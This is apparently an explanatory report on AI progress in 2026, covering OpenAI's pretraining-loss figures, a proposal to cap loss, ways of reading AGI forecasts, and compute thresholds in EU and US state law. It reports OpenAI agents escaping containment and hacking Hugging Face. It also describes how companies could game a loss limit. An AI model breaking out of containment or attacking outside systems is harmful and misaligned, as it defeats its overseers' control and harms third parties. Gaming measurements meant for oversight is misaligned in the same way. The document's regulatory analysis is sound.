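Pretraining loss can help test whether reasoning training explains all of the progress. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so improvements in reinforcement learning cannot lower it.

The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

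On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He describes most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

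Two days later METR fitted trend lines to the data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, show that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

There are several reasons not to conclude that AI research now goes seven times as fast. The series has only 13 models, so a few recent ones determine the new slope. OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase, which gives little direct evidence of how well they predict a medical record or a statute. METR also points out that capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) explains METR's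 suggestion, made on December 5, that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. If the newer models gained less from longer reasoning than older ones did, for example, a large improvement in pretraining would produce a smaller rise in their test scores. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

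Others question the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI used a small amount of text, and that GPT-4o splits text into pieces differently from GPT-4, which may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

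The most serious alternative explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. Its pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Delayed results from ordinary human research, arriving together with a larger supply of chips, could then have produced the sudden drop.

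A rough calculation supports taking the catch-up explanation seriously. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the mathematical results of mid-2026, the loss fell by 0.15, an average of about 0.045 a year. If OpenAI's methods had improved steadily at that rate but its models had not benefited until 2026, the graph would still show a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall. A company that is only catching up will eventually run out of saved-up improvements, so if the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, this explanation will become much harder to defend.

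### The proposal to limit loss

Pachocki wants to use loss to slow development as well as to track it. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. A developer cannot get around a limit on loss by pretraining more efficiently, as it could with a limit on training compute.

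The main difficulty with pretraining loss as a measure is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, values loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks a limit based on it would need other measures too. A company that had reached the limit would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. It could also look for better training methods while it waited and apply them all when the limit rose.

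Pachocki had himself acknowledged that loss does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and he named three other problems. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a value such as 0.76 does not show which dangerous abilities a model has, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. That minimum must be above zero, because text will always be partly unpredictable.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They point out that companies could cheat. For example, a company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give that letter a probability of zero, and since −ln(*p*) grows without limit as *p* approaches zero,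 its measured loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but a company could make subtler changes to the training data, the way it splits text or the task that the model learns. It would sometimes be unclear whether the company was cheating or had just changed its methods.

They also worry that current models may already have had enough pretraining for further reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI system better than any human AI researcher. That system could find a way to build more capable systems without lowering the loss. And if companies kept discovering better algorithms during the pause, someone could steal those discoveries, or a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

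Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they prefer others. They think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of test text, and that companies could amend the standard as people found ways around it. A later burst of progress would make the pause harmful only if the burst did more harm than the extra time did good. They make a persuasive case for using loss as one limit among several, as long as someone independent judges compliance, which Pachocki's proposal does not provide for. Loss would be a poor sole limit, because it would not have shown the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3.

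### What a government can verify

A government can test released models without any company's cooperation and see whether their scores are rising faster than before. These tests would eventually reveal a large acceleration, but with a delay as long as the gap between internal use and public release. Without that cooperation, the government cannot measure the pretraining loss of an unreleased model, find out how much compute goes to research, or learn what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

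An official body with access to AI companies could use their records to see when employees first received each model and how each company used its chips. To compare loss across companies, the body could keep a secret collection of recent text and watch each company run its pretrained model on it. Companies split text into pieces of different lengths, so the body should divide the total loss by the number of characters, not pieces. This test would not reveal a stronger model that a company had failed to declare, and the body would still need experts to look for cheating.

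Even with access to AI companies, outsiders could not establish how much of an acceleration AI has caused. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could give only a subjective figure of 80%. A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for a few months and comparing their results with those of other teams. Few companies would volunteer to slow down part of their research, and progress on large training runs is hard to credit to a single team. Governments will probably have to plan without knowing precisely how much AI contributed. They can still insist on timely figures for the pace of progress, which determines how long they have to prepare.

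## Forecasting arrival and reading the forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A full timeline gives a probability for every year, but people usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. In 2026 forecasters published medians from 2027 to 2050 for milestones that a newspaper might call AGI. A ministry that needs six years to reform vocational training can't finish by the earliest of these dates, but it could wait until the 2040s to start if it relied on the latest.

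In their RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a strong signal, because it appears in surveys, prediction platforms and models, but rate any particular year as a weak one. They also point out that forecasters read each other's work and often know each other, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Surveys of AI researchers

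AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is probably the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents in October 2023. Each respondent gave probabilities for three years, for example 10% by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2110. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The fitted curve supplies probabilities for years that nobody was asked about. The method used to combine the curves can matter even more. If three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, their mean is 40% but their median is 20%.

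The wording of the question had a much larger effect. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. It asked others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median answer was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the difference to deployment time, but AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so a consistent group would expect full automation no later than machines that can do every task. The 69-year gap therefore comes from how people react to the wording.

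Comparisons between surveys can also mislead when the respondents change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for "every task" fell from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation fell from 2164 to 2116. But AI Impacts had also gone from about 700 respondents at two publication venues to 2,778 at six. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 2060 among researchers first contacted in 2019, almost the same as the 2058 from a 2016 survey. Among people who answered both times, however, the median moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that comparing only the two headline dates would have missed.

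The 2023 respondents answered before reasoning models existed and before AI agents could complete tasks that take a person a day, so a briefing that still cites 2047 as "what experts think" is about three years out of date.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

A panel avoids the problem of changing respondents by questioning the same people repeatedly. The best known is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, so named for their unusually accurate forecasts of world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote out their reasons.

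In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The top level of the scale is an effect as momentous as the rise of humans. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts who answered both times raised their average by 0.2 points and the superforecasters by 0.39. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI.

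Expert panels can still be asked bad questions. For LEAP's first report, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who sees a 30% chance of unmistakably rapid progress would answer 30%, but so would someone who is certain that progress will be moderate and expects 30% of the panel to misjudge it. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes the correction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* adds that respondents had only those three options. Even the "slow" one included household robots that make coffee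 and load a dishwasher, so respondents who expected less progress than that had no suitable option.

Superforecasters' skill also may not carry over to AGI, because they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. In an earlier tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

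### Prediction platforms

Platforms such as Metaculus combine forecasts from anyone who wants to take part and score them for accuracy. The forecasts respond to news within days, and Metaculus has a good record on short, precise questions. Its median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

A forecasting platform has to define exactly what would settle a question before it can score it, and that usually means picking a narrower target than most people have in mind. Narrower targets are easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys. Real-money markets also attract few traders for distant events, because most people don't want to lock up money for ten years. Someone who owns shares in AI companies could therefore shift the price, and the headline, cheaply.

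### Models built on compute

Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI and then project when a developer could afford it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra based the requirement largely on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, and got a median date of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite later models of this kind that use newer trends and give dates around 2030.

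In its simplest form the calculation is

years to wait = log(*R* / *C*) / log(*g*)

where *R* is the compute required, *C* is the compute of the largest training run today, and *g* is the factor by which compute grows each year, including gains in efficiency. Estimates of *R* differ enormously. Suppose two analysts disagree about it by a factor of a million. With fivefold annual growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, *g* is 15, and their dates are only about five years apart. If money or chips ran short and *g* fell to 2, their dates would be 20 years apart. A planner who receives such a forecast should therefore ask about future investment before asking about the brain.

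Tom Davidson extended this approach in 2023 by including the effect of AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI. In his model, going from AI that helps slightly with research to AI that replaces researchers could take a few years instead of decades. That estimate depends mainly on how much research AI can take over, which outsiders cannot measure well. Nobody has systematically replicated either model, or shown that matching the brain's computation would be enough to produce AGI.

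### Extrapolated trends

Extrapolation starts from something measured, such as METR's time horizon, and extends the line. The forecaster still has to decide how far the line must go and how steep it is. Suppose the best agents had a 16-hour horizon in April 2026:

| Horizon that counts as arrival | Doubling every three months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | February 2027 | April 2028 |
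| One working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | May 2030 |

Both doubling times fit METR's data, but over different periods. Some forecasters also expect the doublings to speed up. If the next one took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. The trend would then reach any target, however high, before September 2029.

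In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call these problems "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had used the method to forecast when an AI would be so useful for programming that a company would rather fire its software engineers than give it up. In August the group switched to extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. That measure is closer to what they want to predict, but much of the evidence for it comes from engineers' own estimates, which have been badly wrong before.

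In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods to forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research judgement gave July or September 2027, extending engineers' reported speed-up gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI performs gave late 2027. Their full model gave February 2027 after they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of faster progress.

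The dates are close together partly because most of the methods depend on METR's assessment of Anthropic, on Anthropic's own figures, or on both. The group inferred from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. They attribute the discrepancy mostly to errors in the model rather than in the measurement. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, its effect would be about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and said that the modelling might contain errors.

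### The forecasts of 2026 side by side

Sentinel, another forecasting group, also changed its forecast in November and now expects superhuman AI in about 2028 instead of 2031 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

| Forecaster | When | Exact target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the labour cost | 2050, if it happens this century |
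| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own, easier criteria | About 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, on the same condition |
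| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

The condition on the LEAP dates is easy to miss. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and then, supposing that it would, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. (This treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given them, so it is approximate.)

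The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that beats top experts has a midpoint of roughly the start of 2028, about 30 years earlier than 2057. The gap has three possible sources.

The difference in targets explains little of the gap between the two forecasts. The AI Futures Project's milestone demands more ability than LEAP's, because it compares AI with top experts rather than the 90th-percentile professional, so on ability alone its date should be later. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale, affordable and widely recognised by the panel as AGI. Three years is a guess at the delay these conditions add, but it is probably not too low.

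LEAP's experts answered before the proofs of the summer and autumn and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. If they have since moved their forecast three years earlier, as Sentinel did, the date of the poll accounts for another three years of the difference. But that change cut Sentinel's remaining wait by more than half. If LEAP's experts also halved their wait, their forecast would now be about 2042, and the date of the poll would account for 15 years. That seems unlikely, because the panel's forecasts changed little over the previous nine months.

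That leaves somewhere between 12 and 24 years of real disagreement. The calculation is crude, but independent evidence also suggests that the disagreement is large. In their November debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo gave odds that differed more than twofold. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

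Much of the dispute is about whether larger versions of current systems, with modest improvements, can do everything that people do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has argued that language models lack an adequate model of the world and cannot plan properly, so AGI needs a different design. Forecasters also disagree about how much AI progress will speed up further AI research. Someone who expects a strong feedback loop can forecast AGI in 2028 from the same evidence that someone else uses to forecast it in 2050.

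The median dates from Metaculus and LEAP's superforecasters were 14 years apart, although the forecasts were made within months of each other. Metaculus's easier target must explain some of the gap, but its users also differ from the superforecasters, and there is no way to separate the two effects using only the published medians.

### Forecasts that came too late

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI until it arrives, but many forecasts of smaller milestones have resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and finds that nearly every group expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

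Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI Impacts polled more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In 2026 AI produced computer-checked proofs for the Navier–Stokes problem and, working with a mathematician, the Riemann hypothesis, both Millennium Prize problems. Todd's own estimate was hardly better, at a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

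Other forecasts were out of date almost at once. In a LEAP survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By Todd's figures, AI had reached 53% before 2026 began. In spring 2026, the experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the poll closed.

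Todd says his earlier forecasts erred partly because he doubted that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

### Forecasts that came too early

Predictions about whole jobs have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September it had settled five. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true on time. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists unnecessary by 2021, and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025. Five predictions, chosen because they were prominent, are too small and selective a sample to judge anyone's accuracy. But acting on a premature forecast can do harm. A health ministry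 that had stopped training radiologists because of Hinton's prediction, for example, would have created a shortage.

Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the last 18 months. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This conflicts less with the Ledger's results than it seems to, because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

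*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed account of rapid progress, is the most thoroughly graded forecast. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. An article on Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up that AI gave to research, the most important quantity in the forecast, was only 17% of the predicted amount. By November, however, Lifland and colleagues put that speed-up five months ahead of the forecast, based on METR's assessment. Grades for quantities that are hard to measure can change this much within a year.

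Readers also misunderstood the date in the title of *AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later. The two differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. If someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, one of the co-authors suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

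In these records, forecasters expected AI to pass tests and solve well-defined problems later than it did, and sometimes expected it to replace workers much sooner than it has. Most also correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now. LEAP's definition of AGI covers whole occupations, so the benchmark errors are a reason to move its date earlier, but by fewer years than the mathematics forecasts were off.

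Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed past predictions and found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever asked, and that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed. Their sample was only 95 predictions, but the 2023 survey's date of 2047 and LEAP's date of 2050 also fall in that range, since both were 24 years away when people gave them. A date that stays the same distance away may reflect a feeling that AGI is "possible, but not soon" more than any calculation.

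### Forecasters' interests and their effect on the future

Company leaders have a reason to predict that AGI will arrive early, since doing so helps them raise money and recruit. Sarma and colleagues describe a circle in which the firms that spend the most also make the boldest claims, so the spending and the claims seem to confirm each other. A company may also spend heavily because it fears losing to a rival, whatever it believes about when AGI will arrive, so investment is weaker evidence of early arrival than its size suggests.

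Independent forecasters have commitments too. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow frontier development, and an arrival date of 2027 makes that more urgent. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute had made superforecasters sound too "bullish" about AI beating them. Good Judgment had a commercial interest in saying so, but its advice to read the full report rather than the summary is sound. Such interests are a reason to check a forecaster's method and record, but they do not show that a date is wrong.

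Forecasts can also change what happens. Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip became a schedule for the semiconductor industry, and he later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A forecast that AGI will arrive early could also help fulfil itself by attracting money and talent, or defeat itself by prompting governments to intervene. If governments read the AI Futures Project's forecast and halt frontier development, AGI will probably not arrive in 2027, and nobody will learn whether the forecast was right. The group's forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so its date does not apply if governments respond this way.

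### A procedure for reading a forecast

An official can take most forecasts apart in an hour:

1. **Copy out the exact milestone.** Note whether it concerns one field, such as AI research, or all office work, and whether the system only has to exist or must also be on sale.
2. **Find the conditions.** Multiply them out where possible, as with LEAP's 80%. Where a forecast assumes no slowdown, ask for a second date that allows for one.
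3. **Find out what kind of date it is.** A most likely year, a median and a 10% chance can be decades apart.
4. **Check when people answered and who they were.** For a change since last time, look for people who answered both times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows individuals for this reason, since an average can move only because different people took part.
5. **Change the input that matters most.** For a trend, try another doubling time. For the AI Futures Project's dates, try a speed-up of 1.2 instead of 1.7. If the date moves by years, quote a range.
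6. **Look up the forecaster's record and interests.** Give more weight to results on the same kind of question, because someone who predicted benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting jobs.
7. **Turn the date into a probability for the decision.** Ask how likely the milestone is before the plan could be ready, and compare that with the probability at which the plan becomes worthwhile.

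With the last step, an official often doesn't need to decide who is right. Suppose a plan would take until 2039 to complete. LEAP's median expert gives about a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by then, and the AI Futures Project would give a much higher one. In the earlier examples, the break-even probability was 0.5% for a year of staff work and 25% for a €500 million computing programme. Both forecasts justify the staff work, but only the AI Futures Project's justifies the computing programme, so an official should spend time examining the disagreement when deciding on the programme.

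It is better to prepare separately for an early and a late arrival, as in scenario planning, than to average the two groups' dates. The midpoint between 2028 and 2050 is 2039, which neither group singles out. A plan built around that year would be too late if AGI arrived early and possibly wasteful if it arrived late.

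## Setting thresholds in laws and contracts

Officials can plan around a 20 percent chance of AGI, but laws and contracts need a threshold that a court can enforce, meaning a measured value or finding that triggers a duty once a system reaches it. Nobody has both the authority and an agreed test to certify AGI, so drafters who want to use the term have to appoint someone to decide. Most have instead chosen something easier to establish, such as how much computation went into training a model.

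### Contracts and laws that name AGI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for a share of its revenue and rights to its technology. Under their early terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a decision that its own board would make.

In October 2025, the two companies changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products would last through 2032 in any case. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before a declaration, limits on training compute would apply to its models.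 The companies announced neither a definition of AGI nor a way of choosing the panel, which made the fixed dates important because they limited what either side could lose in a dispute over the term.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal again and removed AGI from the revenue clause. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" five months later, Microsoft's share of the revenue no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

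The US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 tells the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose tasks include studying technologies that could lead to AGI. A loose term does little harm when a law only calls for study, and no company gains or loses a right if the committee decides that AGI exists. The committee's remit also covers AI more advanced than any existing system, so members can start work without agreeing on where AGI begins.

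The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" much as others define AGI, as a system that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could modify itself to escape control. But that definition is mainly a guide to what evaluators should look for. A developer would have to take part only if it had trained the system with more than 10^26 operations.

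Congress has not passed the bill. In August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills, listed only one enacted law, on sexual images published without consent. One of the pending bills would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety review, energy costs and workers' share of the gains. Anyone could check whether that condition had been met, but if Congress never agreed on those laws, the pause would become a permanent ban.

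### The EU's line at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not use the term AGI. These models show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. All providers have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

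Heavier duties apply to a model with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training took more than 10^25 operations. The count includes all computation used to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

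Because the compute threshold only creates a presumption, the outcome can still depend on a model's capabilities. If a model is above the threshold, its provider can contest the presumption but has to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it has to make the case using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

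These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Three American states and the 10^26 line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

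Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes these as bringing the act closer to California's SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

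| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | More than 10^25 operations (presumption), or designation | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force; up to $1 million per violation |
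| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |

The audit is the main novelty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has anything like it, and lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $3 million in less than three hours. The laws therefore rely heavily on publicity and on developers' wish to stay on good terms with regulators.

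With a shared definition, companies don't have to count the same training run in three ways, but a mistake in one state's threshold carries over to the other two. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

SB 53 shows that a law can have a workable threshold for models and still miss an event, because it sets a separate threshold for incidents. OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer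 counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A serious break-in can meet neither condition. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill. A drafter could also fix this gap by making any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers reportable, whether or not anyone is hurt.

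### How to count training operations

For pretraining, a standard estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) and *D* the number of tokens, the pieces of text that the model trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

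Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was almost exactly this size.

The formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama on many benchmarks with less than a tenth of the computation, so the two models would have fallen on opposite sides of the EU's threshold for reasons that had little to do with their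 capabilities.

Under SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, continues pretraining it a few months later with 1.5 × 10^25, and uses another 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the final model passes 10^26 even though no single stage does.

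Efficiency gains cause a bigger problem than counting. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The computation needed would drop below California's threshold at once and below the EU's within about 15 months. Even at the threefold yearly improvement that Negele and colleagues use, it would drop below the EU's in about 25 months.

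A threshold fixed in operations lets dangerous models through as training methods improve. A legislature could lower it sixfold every year to keep it at the same level of capability, but the law would soon cover a great many developers, and eventually people it was never meant to regulate, because small training runs are cheap. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, 10^25 cost $14 million and 2.8 × 10^24 cost about $4 million, which a start-up or a large university project might afford.

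Some drafters would set the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, whereas a relative threshold would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but someone would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. A relative threshold would also miss new models that were as dangerous as earlier leading models but cheaper to train.

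### What Anthropic's disclosure means under these laws

Kaplan disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the article as saying that many took "considerably less". Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it close to the total that must be counted under SB 53. An auditor would still need to check whether Anthropic had counted earlier training that several models share.

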